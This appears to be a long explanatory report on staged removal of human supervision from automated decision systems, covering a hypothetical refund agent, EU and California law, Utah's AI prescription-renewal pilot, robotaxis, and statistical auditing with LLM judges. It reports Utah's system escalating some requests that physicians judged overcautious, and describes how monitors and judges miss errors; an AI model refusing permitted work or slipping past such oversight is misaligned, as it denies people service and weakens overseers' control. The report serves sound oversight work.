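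Regulators disagree about whether software may report X-rays without human review. Oxipit obtained the first European CE mark for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that British rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off every report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal. They want the rules amended once the professions and regulators agree on safety thresholds. Patients may also need persuading. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80 percent of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5 percent supported autonomous AI.

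### Where the law requires a person

Legal requirements apply even where human review isn't worth its cost under the escalation rule. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Refusing a $20 refund probably isn't significant enough, but a clinical diagnosis may be, and Nash and colleagues conclude that hospitals would have to let patients opt out of autonomous reporting. In July 2026, the law firm Garrigues noted that a package of amendments to the GDPR was still awaiting final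 approval.

The EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight must match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context, so the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border work.

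These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Under the amending regulation, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The refund agent would probably fall outside both annexes.

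California's rule is narrower and requires a person to check the system's result before the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the result or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty in addition to any damages.

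The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, the courts will probably have to settle what it means. The burden of proof may limit how far employers can exploit this ambiguity. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer whose manager approves every recommendation without looking at the evidence would have little to show that it did not primarily rely on the system.

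## Removing supervision in stages

Once the shop has decided which refunds its agent may handle alone, it can reduce the clerks' supervision gradually. Commonly, the agent first runs in shadow mode, then clerks approve each decision, then they review decisions soon after they are made, then they audit a sample, and finally they step in only when an alarm goes off. Each type of request can move through these stages separately, so small refunds may reach the last stage while clerks still approve every wholesale order.

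### What each stage can reveal

In shadow mode, clerks still decide every request and the agent records what it would have done. The agent and the clerks will disagree on about 2,960 requests a month if their errors are unrelated. The agent is wrong in 980 of these and the clerk in 1,980. A shop that treated the clerks as always right would put the agent's error rate at almost 3 percent instead of 1 percent, so auditors have to settle all the disagreements, which costs about $5,900 a month. They should also check a sample of the requests on which both agreed, because a clerk and an agent following the same bad rule will make the same mistake.

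The agent's decisions have no effect in shadow mode, so shadow mode can't show their consequences, such as a payment that goes through twice or a fraudster who learns what the agent accepts.

When clerks approve each decision, the agent's proposals start to reach the real payment system. As in a pilot, errors that clerks correct must still count against the agent. Suppose the agent makes ten serious errors a month and clerks catch seven. The three that reach customers are within the shop's limit of five, but all ten would take effect without the clerks.

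In the first unsupervised stage, the agent acts on its own and clerks review every decision soon afterwards, perhaps within a day. The shop learns how quickly they notice a mistake and how much of the money they can recover. Full review still costs $200,000 a month. To save money, the shop could send the agent only a tenth of the requests, but it would then collect evidence a tenth as fast.

Sampled audits can show whether the ordinary error rate is changing, but they reveal little about serious errors unless the shop also keeps reading all the large orders, where such errors are most likely. When staff intervene only on alarm, they see only the faults for which someone built an alarm, so the shop should keep auditing a small sample even then.

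### Promotion, demotion and who decides

The shop might set these conditions, based on its limit of 5 serious errors per 100,000 requests and the assumption that serious errors occur only in large orders:

| Move | What permits it | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode to approval of each decision | At most three serious errors in 3,100 large orders, and an overall error rate shown to be below 2 percent | A serious error that the agent's safeguards should have made impossible |
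| Approval to review soon after | The same result on new cases, counting errors that clerks corrected, and successful reversal of test payments | Six or more serious errors in a month, or more wrongful refusals in any large group of customers than under the clerks |
| Review soon after to sampled audits | At most eight serious errors in three months, and staff find a planted fault within a day | Six or more serious errors in a month, or a fault that staff took more than a day to find |
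| Sampled audits to intervention on alarm | A year of audits within the limits, and staff halt payments within minutes of a test alarm | A failed alarm test, or an audit that puts the error rate above 2 percent |

A major software update should send the new version back to shadow mode, while the old version carries on.

The manager who runs refunds can decide the first move, since clerks still check everything. The later moves expose customers to the agent's errors, so someone who answers for the resulting losses should decide those. That person needs figures from auditors who don't report to the team that built the agent. Restoring supervision should be quicker than removing it. Any clerk on duty should be able to make the agent require approval again at once, and the manager can judge afterwards whether that was necessary.

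A good trigger for demotion rarely demotes a good agent. If the improved agent makes 1 serious error in 80,000 requests, it will make six or more in only about 0.2 percent of months. The original agent, which averages ten a month, would do so in 93 percent of months. These figures assume that the shop hears of every serious error.

The shop has to write the conditions before it sees any results, because afterwards it can usually find a measure on which the agent did well. Suppose an unfit agent has a 5 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests. If the shop chooses the test afterwards, the agent's chance of qualifying rises to 23 percent, because it needs to pass only one of the five. The shop will also be under pressure to promote the agent, because each month of full review costs $200,000. The shop can change a condition that turns out to be badly chosen, but it should then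 test the agent on new cases.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) described it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules if Doctronic kept to the terms of the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although the published copy is headed "draft".

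The contract covers 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system then checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It either authorises the renewal or refers the case to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also request a physician at any time.

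Supervision falls in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Other accounts differ from the contract, under which a physician would see all of the first 1,250 patients' renewals. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, then a random 10 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes the second phase as a 10 percent sample.

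The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no passing threshold for any measure. The state later added that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase begins, but that phrase does not specify how much disagreement, or what kind of error, would prevent that phase from starting.

### What 250 cases can show

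Even if all 250 patients' renewals were free of error, the rule of three would only put the error rate below about 1.2 percent. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At 20,000 renewals, a 1.2 percent error rate would mean 240 wrong renewals. If physicians catch only 70 percent of errors, finding none in 250 cases only shows that the rate is below 1.7 percent. Completing the second phase without an error would lower the upper limit to about 0.24 percent if physicians miss nothing.

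The 250 patients also have to cover 192 drugs, little more than one patient per drug, so a fault that affects a single drug could easily go unseen. Under the version Nolan reported, the nine drug classes in the contract would give 2,250 reviewed renewals. If none were wrong, that would be enough to put the overall error rate below about 0.13 percent, but the limit for any one class would still be 1.2 percent.

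Evidence from before the launch adds little. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. That is how often its treatment plans agreed with clinicians' in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations; its leading diagnosis agreed in 81 percent. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, which lends the system limited support here because diagnosing a new complaint is a different job from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

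### The published results

In May 2026 the state released results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. They considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overcautious.

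Physicians agreed with the system on about 85 of every 100 requests, endorsing about 66 renewals and 19 escalations. They queried six or seven renewals and thought nine escalations unnecessary. The state welcomed this overcaution in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. As with any update, physicians would then have to check its renewals again before the state reduced supervision.

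A second physician reviewed the queried renewals and usually thought the extra information wasn't needed. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. This way of counting is generous. If each physician, judging separately, would approve a bad renewal half the time, at least one of them would approve it 75 percent of the time. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agree with the system as often as with each other. The clearest test of that claim would be to have two physicians separately judge the same random cases without seeing the system's answer.

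Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

### Agreement with a physician and a good outcome

A physician can agree with a renewal that harms the patient. In this pilot, physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new illness, the physician might make the same mistake as the system.

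In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed information that a full health record may contain but a record of filled prescriptions may not, such as kidney function, blood pressure trends, a recent pregnancy, and a specialist's decision to stop the drug. The office acknowledged that this information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records, or offer them a free video appointment, but not require either.

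Finding out whether patients do well would mean following them for months and comparing them with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. The comparison should include people who went without a drug because the system escalated their request, since missing blood pressure pills can also cause harm. Utah plans to track adherence, safety and cost, but it scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. As a result, it had no robust evidence of benefit around April, according to the state's status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

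According to the same page, there were no serious safety incidents, and disagreements between physicians and the system were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings leave out mistakes that both made. The absence of reported incidents is also weak evidence, because a patient who falls ill two months after a renewal may not connect the illness to the renewal.

### The medical board's objection

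On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years.

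The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the data with them. Having physicians approve every renewal is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it doesn't show that the second would be safe.

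In response to the objections, the state proposed in its May memo to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list and to add questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. It also proposed regular physician visits and laboratory tests for some drugs, although it described the list in the same memo as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Clinicians identified these risks by reading the list of drugs. Counting errors in 250 cases might not have revealed them, since few if any of those patients would have been taking flecainide.

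Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised different criticisms in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She found little pre-launch evidence of how well the system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation. She also questioned who would be accountable for errors, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The state has since proposed deleting the clause that ruled out malpractice claims and lifting the cap on damages for renewals. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello considered most of the drugs low-risk but warned that approving one use of AI quickly leads to much wider use.

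About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described a physician approving every renewal. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs. The published results therefore come from a supervised system and give no direct evidence of how it performs without supervision.

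Utah set clearer conditions for a later pilot, in which Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 percent each month. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the system can move to the next stage only if it agrees with reviewing physicians at least 95 percent of the time and misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not get the drug. Nolla also met with the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

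Doctronic's results show why such a figure has to be set first. Under a 95 percent standard, its renewals would fail on the first physician's judgement (91 percent) but pass if either physician's approval were enough (97 percent). Nolla's second condition is strict, but meeting it may prove little. If only five of the first 100 patients should be stopped and the system catches all five, it could still miss up to 45 percent of such patients.

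### Waymo's safety case and Tesla's monitors

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, decides when its cars may drive with nobody at the wheel. The company examines the hardware, the driving behaviour and the running of the fleet, then combines the results with engineering judgement. It does not rely on a single number, because a car that drives well may still have weak brakes or be supported by poorly trained remote staff.

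*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo organises this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Waymo starts with the claim that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. It divides this into narrower claims, for example that the cars avoid collisions others would cause, and attaches test results to each. A reviewer can then see which claims have weak support. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò and colleagues propose criteria for approving each new software release, including predicted collision risk, performance in collision-avoidance tests and cybersecurity.

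In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In simulations of 16 fatal crashes, the model avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had to react, and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. The sample is small and Waymo's own researchers reconstructed the crashes, but the simulations test the software on rare, dangerous situations that might not occur in months of ordinary driving. An equivalent for Doctronic would be a large set of invented patients, each with a reason to refuse renewal that the system has to find.

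Waymo also removes supervision in steps. In San Francisco, it first drove with trained staff at the wheel, began carrying employees without a human driver in 2022, and opened the service to everyone in 2024. Its crash record since then can be compared with that of human drivers, but Utah can't yet make a similar comparison for unsupervised renewals. California requires permits for driverless service, but Waymo largely judges its own readiness. The published papers don't give the numerical thresholds Waymo uses, so outsiders can't check whether a given release met them.

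Tesla has published less about its reasons for removing supervision. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In October, chief executive Elon Musk predicted that the company would remove these monitors from large parts of the city by year's end. In January 2026, Tesla began offering rides in a few cars without monitors, while the rest of the fleet kept them. Observers reported that another car followed some of these cars, which would have kept a form of supervision outside the vehicle.

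Starting with a few cars limits the harm from a mistake, but Tesla announced a date without publishing a test that its cars had to pass first. In October 2025 it reported more than 250,000 miles of robotaxi driving in Austin. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing an injury rate no worse than human drivers' would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, about 16 times as many. Tesla's total was higher by January, but probably still well short. Tesla also has data from billions of miles that customers drove with its driver-assistance software. That data can reveal faults, but it doesn't show what the software would have done alone, because customers were supposed to step in when needed. Tesla may have strong internal evidence, and publishing it would let others judge whether it was enough.

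### How software agents are supervised in practice

Companies that use software agents often rely on people's impressions when they decide how much supervision to remove. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal benchmark for their agent and relied on methods such as user feedback or side-by-side trials of two versions. Such a team may know that its users are satisfied but would struggle to show that the rate of serious errors is below a stated limit.

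The agents in the survey were mostly at the earlier stages. Most ran for only a few steps before a person intervened, and most delivered their results to people rather than to other software, so someone could catch an error before acting on it. The survey can't show whether the agents with less supervision had proved reliable enough for it.

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy used records of behaviour instead of a survey. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code, nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, so most users still saw results often. The growth was fairly smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were gradually giving the agent more freedom as well as using more capable models.

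People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on complex ones. One explanation is that complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions can bring a person in at the right moment, but they don't help when the agent is confident and wrong.

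Anthropic concluded that oversight doesn't require approval of every action, as long as people can see what the agent is doing and step in. The study covers only one company's products. It measured how much freedom people gave their agents, but not how often the agents' unsupervised work was wrong.

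## Measuring the error rate of live decisions

Once clerks stop approving the refund agent's decisions, nobody looks at most of its errors. The shop still gets daily figures on complaints, completed requests and escalations, but none of them shows how often the agent is wrong. To measure the error rate, the shop has to sample completed decisions by a known rule and check them.

### Complaints, completion rates and escalation rates

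Suppose 600 of the agent's 1,000 monthly errors are wrongful refusals and 400 are wrongful payments. If one in five wrongly refused customers complains, the shop learns of 120 errors. Few, if any, customers will report the wrongful payments, because people rarely complain about money they shouldn't have received. If one in ten of the 1,400 customers the agent rightly refused also complains, that adds another 140 complaints. The shop then has 260 complaints, more than half of them unjustified, and has learned of only about 12 percent of the agent's errors.

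Complaints can also fall while errors rise, for example if an update makes the agent pay more doubtful claims. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. This share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many people don't report harmful content, some because they were looking for it, and rare kinds of harmful content get too few reports to show a trend.

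The completion rate is the share of requests the agent finishes without a technical failure, including those it wrongly refuses. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed check. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. Software simulated the customers, so the result doesn't show how often real customers meet such defects.

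A falling escalation rate is just as ambiguous. If the share of requests the agent hands over drops from 10 percent to 5, the agent may have improved, or it may have stopped recognising the hard ones. The shop can only find out by checking requests the agent handled itself.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Some errors are discovered only weeks later, such as when a returned parcel turns out to be empty. Suppose 150 wrong payments from each month are eventually discovered this way. The shop learns of 40 percent by the end of the month, 80 percent a month later, and the rest a month after that. At the end of March, its records show 150 wrong payments for January, 120 for February and 60 for March. The agent seems to be improving quickly, though it made as many wrong payments in March as in January.

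To correct for the delay, the shop can compare months at the same age, or divide each count by the share that has usually surfaced by then. For March, that gives 60 / 0.4 = 150. Insurers make a similar adjustment for claims that customers haven't reported yet. The adjustment fails if the delay itself changes, for instance because the warehouse takes longer to open parcels.

Wrongful refusals may never surface, because the customer may shop elsewhere instead of complaining. Rightly refused customers may leave too, so lost customers are weak evidence of error. An auditor has to reopen a random sample of refusals and ask for the missing photograph or the item itself. Some customers won't answer. If 25 of 100 audited refusals were wrong, 60 were right and 15 can't be settled, the shop should report that between 25 and 40 percent were wrong. Leaving out the 15 would give 29 percent, but that estimate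 is sound only if the agent was wrong about as often with customers who didn't reply as with those who did.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) also recommends reporting a range when part of the evidence is missing. In one example, the evaluator had no usable evidence about a fifth of an agent's tasks. The range for the agent's success rate was 44.5 to 64.5 percent, which contained the true value of 52.5 percent. Extrapolating from the agent's short tasks gave 43.1 percent, which was below the range.

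### Random and weighted audit samples

An audit sample is a set of completed decisions that the shop selects by a known rule and checks carefully. A random sample of 1,000 requests a month is enough to estimate the overall error rate, but there is about a 90 percent chance that it includes no serious errors.

The shop can improve its chances of finding a serious error by auditing the requests where such errors are most likely. If the riskiest tenth of requests contains 60 percent of the serious errors, 1,000 audits drawn from that tenth have about a 45 percent chance of including at least one, compared with 10 percent for audits drawn at random from all requests. But auditing only that tenth leaves the error rate among the other 90,000 requests unmeasured. The shop should therefore divide the requests into groups, called strata, and sample each at its own rate.

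The results then need weighting. Suppose auditors read 500 requests from the riskiest tenth and find 30 errors, and read 500 of the others and find two. The raw error rate is 32 in 1,000, or 3.2 percent, which is far too high because the sample contains so many risky requests. To correct this, the shop multiplies each stratum's error rate by its share of all requests and adds the results:

0.1 × 30/500 + 0.9 × 2/500 = 0.96 percent

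Equivalently, each audited request from the riskiest tenth stands for 20 requests, and each of the others stands for 180. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples, as long as every request has a known chance of selection above zero. Any sampling rates that meet this condition will work for the two strata.

How the shop splits its audits depends on what it most wants to learn. Suppose, as in the earlier error curve, the riskiest tenth contains 600 of the 1,000 errors:

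| Audits in the riskiest tenth / elsewhere | Chance of finding a serious error | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 | 10 percent | 0.31 points |
| 284 / 716 | 18 percent | 0.26 points |
| 500 / 500 | 28 percent | 0.29 points |
| 900 / 100 | 42 percent | 0.60 points |
| 1,000 / 0 | 45 percent | no estimate |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. With only 100 audits outside the riskiest tenth, each one represents 900 requests, so one more error among them raises the estimated overall rate by 0.9 percentage points. The 284 / 716 split gives the most precise estimate because it assigns audits in proportion to each stratum's size times the standard deviation of its results.

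Even the best of these samples will usually miss most serious errors. If serious errors occur only in large orders, as assumed earlier, the shop should read all 2,000 large orders each month, for $4,000, and audit the rest at random. Software should draw the sample, because auditors who choose their own cases tend to pick interesting or easy ones. Requests with missing records should stay in the sample, marked as unsettled, because the fault that caused an error may also have lost the record. Auditors also miss some errors, and the shop can estimate what share they miss by planting known errors, as it does with reviewers.

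### Two published measurements

Pinterest draws a daily sample in which, according to Dobi and colleagues, each item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views times a risk score from the company's safety software. A small constant keeps that chance above zero even for items with low scores. The company divides each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection, so the risk scores affect which items it checks but don't bias the result. The same sample gives separate rates for different countries, parts of the site and ages of content.

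A language model labels the sampled items. This was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review alone, and the decisions were of similar quality. Pinterest had run the system daily for over a year, but it keeps the violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well Pinterest controls harmful content. Meta uses a similar method for Facebook, sampling more heavily where violations are more common and reporting a range with 95 percent confidence, such as 18 to 20 in every 10,000 views.

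*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) measured how often a customer-service agent was correct in live use. Reviewers checked 1,508 sessions handled by the agent and 1,508 handled by an older system that retrieved documents to answer questions. They judged 89.52 percent of the agent's sessions correct, compared with 79.00 percent of the older system's. If the sessions were a random sample, the uncertainty would be only about 1.5 percentage points for the agent and 2 for the older system. But customers reached the two systems through different entry points and were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may be due to the agent getting easier questions. The agent's own error rate, about one session in ten, is more useful than that difference for deciding about supervision.

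### Automated judges and their correction

Language models can read every decision cheaply, so many developers use one as an automated judge. For rare errors, however, a judge that seems accurate can give a badly wrong error rate. Suppose a judge flags 90 percent of the refund agent's errors and clears 98 percent of its correct decisions:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
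| Correct decisions | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 2.9 percent of decisions as errors when only 1 percent are wrong, so more than two thirds of its flags are false. False alarms matter most because correct decisions are so common. Even a judge with far fewer false alarms has this problem when violations are rarer. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, so about half of its flags are false.

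The shop can correct the reported rate if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Let θ be the true error rate, *s* the share of errors the judge flags, and *f* the share of correct decisions it wrongly flags. The reported rate *q* is then

*q* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Moving *f* to the left gives *q* − *f* = θ(*s* − *f*), so

θ = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the refund agent, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 1 percent. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for a failure rate, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the equivalent for a success rate.

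The shop has to estimate *s* and *f* by having people check some of the same decisions. Small mistakes in *f* have a large effect on the corrected error rate. If the judge wrongly flags 2.5 percent of correct decisions but the shop believes the figure is 2 percent, the corrected error rate is about 1.6 percent instead of 1 percent.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the shop measures *f* on 1,000 correct decisions and *s* on 100 known errors, the paper's formula gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.50 points, even with the judge run on all 100,000 decisions. Reading 1,000 random decisions without the judge gives a standard error of 0.31 points. To match that with the judge, the shop would have to check about 2,600 correct decisions. It could reuse those checks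 in later months only if the judge's error rates stayed the same. The paper also shows how to divide the checks between correct and wrong decisions. When errors are rare, most checks should go to correct decisions, because *f* contributes nearly all the uncertainty.

### Combining a judge with random audits

In prediction-powered inference, auditors check a random sample of live decisions, and the shop uses the judge's results to adjust for chance differences between that sample and the whole. The estimate is

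audited error rate + λ × (judge's rate on all decisions − judge's rate on the audited ones)

where λ sets how much weight the judge gets. The original method, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, amounts to setting λ to 1 here. It requires no assumption about how good the judge is.

Suppose auditors find 12 errors in 1,000 random decisions, an error rate of 1.2 percent. The judge flags 3.2 percent of the same 1,000 but only 2.88 percent of all decisions, which suggests that the sample happens to contain more errors than usual. With λ at 1, the estimated error rate is 1.2 + 2.88 − 3.2 = 0.88 percent.

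This judge raises so many false alarms that giving it full weight makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original method can do worse than using the labels alone, and chooses the judge's weight, λ, to make the estimate as precise as possible. The best λ approximately equals the covariance between the auditors' and the judge's verdicts, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. For the refund agent, λ is 0.31, and the estimate becomes 1.10 percent.

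| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, corrected with 1,100 checked decisions | 0.50 points |
| 1,000 random audits with λ at 1 | 0.45 points |
| 1,000 random audits alone | 0.31 points |
| 1,000 random audits with λ at 0.31 | 0.27 points |
| 500 audits of flagged decisions and 500 of cleared ones | 0.15 points |

With λ at 0.31, the 1,000 audits combined with the judge estimate the error rate about as precisely as nearly 1,400 audits would without it. If the judge cleared 99.8 percent of correct decisions instead of 98 percent, they would match about 3,700 audits without a judge.

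In the last row, the shop uses the judge to define the strata instead. Nearly a third of flagged decisions are wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 of the others, so they make good strata. With the results weighted as before, the standard error is half that of random audits alone. The shop still has to audit decisions that the judge cleared, because they include the 100 errors it missed.

### When a judge's mistakes change

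Correcting a judge's results with figures from an earlier test is safe only if the judge still makes each kind of mistake as often as it did in that test. Suppose an update leaves the refund agent's error rate at 1 percent but makes its explanations longer, and the judge now wrongly flags 3 percent of correct decisions instead of 2. The old correction gives an error rate of 2.1 percent, so the agent's error rate seems to have doubled. If the update instead changes the kind of errors the agent makes, and the judge catches only half as many, the old correction gives about 0.5 percent, and the agent seems to have improved.

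Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one correction for two models can make a comparison between them badly misleading. The correction divides by *s* − *f*, a measure of the judge's quality, so a poor judge magnifies any mistake in the correction. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on this measure when marking one model's answers and only 0.09 when marking the other's. With a shared correction, the comparison could favour the less accurate model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before trusting a shared correction.

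Longer tasks can also make a judge less reliable. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges that marked agents' work on websites. The judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18 to 48 percent in the longest third. In their own partly simulated test of four agents, applying the same correction to every agent produced errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Random audits with known selection probabilities kept the average error below 0.3 percentage points for every agent.

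Lee and colleagues prefer the shared correction because it stays valid when the mix of cases changes, as long as the judge's mistakes depend only on whether a decision is right. Ameur and colleagues' results suggest that this condition often fails for agents, whose records vary in length and kind. The shop can audit a sample of its live decisions each month, so it has little reason to rely on this condition.

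A judge can also mention errors in its notes without flagging them. In 220 of the conversations that Zhang, Wang and Lei examined, the judge's notes mentioned a suspected bug 125 times. The scoring form had headings only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalisation, so the judge filed almost every note about order confirmation or the cart under tone. The quality gate did not use the scores, and no conversation failed. If the gate never flags anything, *s* and *f* are both zero, and the correction can't give an error rate because its formula divides zero by zero. The shop's judge therefore needs a heading for each kind of error in the written definition, and the shop should plant an error to confirm that a flag reaches someone.

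### Noticing a rise in errors

The shop may have an accurate estimate of last month's error rate and still be slow to notice that the agent is getting worse. Suppose auditors read 250 random requests a week, or 1,000 in a four-week month. At an error rate of 1 percent, they find 2.5 errors a week on average.

A control chart plots each week's count and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation is about 1.6, so the limit is 7.2, and eight or more errors raise an alarm. If the agent doesn't change, the chart raises a false alarm about once every 240 weeks. If the error rate doubles to 2 percent, the chance of eight or more errors in a given week is 13 percent, and the alarm takes seven and a half weeks on average.

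A control chart wastes evidence because it judges each week separately. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses. After each week's count *x*, the shop calculates

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. To detect a rise in the weekly average from 2.5 to 5, the best value of *k* is (5 − 2.5) / ln 2, or about 3.6. While the agent performs normally, *S* tends to fall back to zero. After the error rate doubles, it rises by about 1.4 a week. With *h* at 8, false alarms occur at most once every 250 weeks on average.

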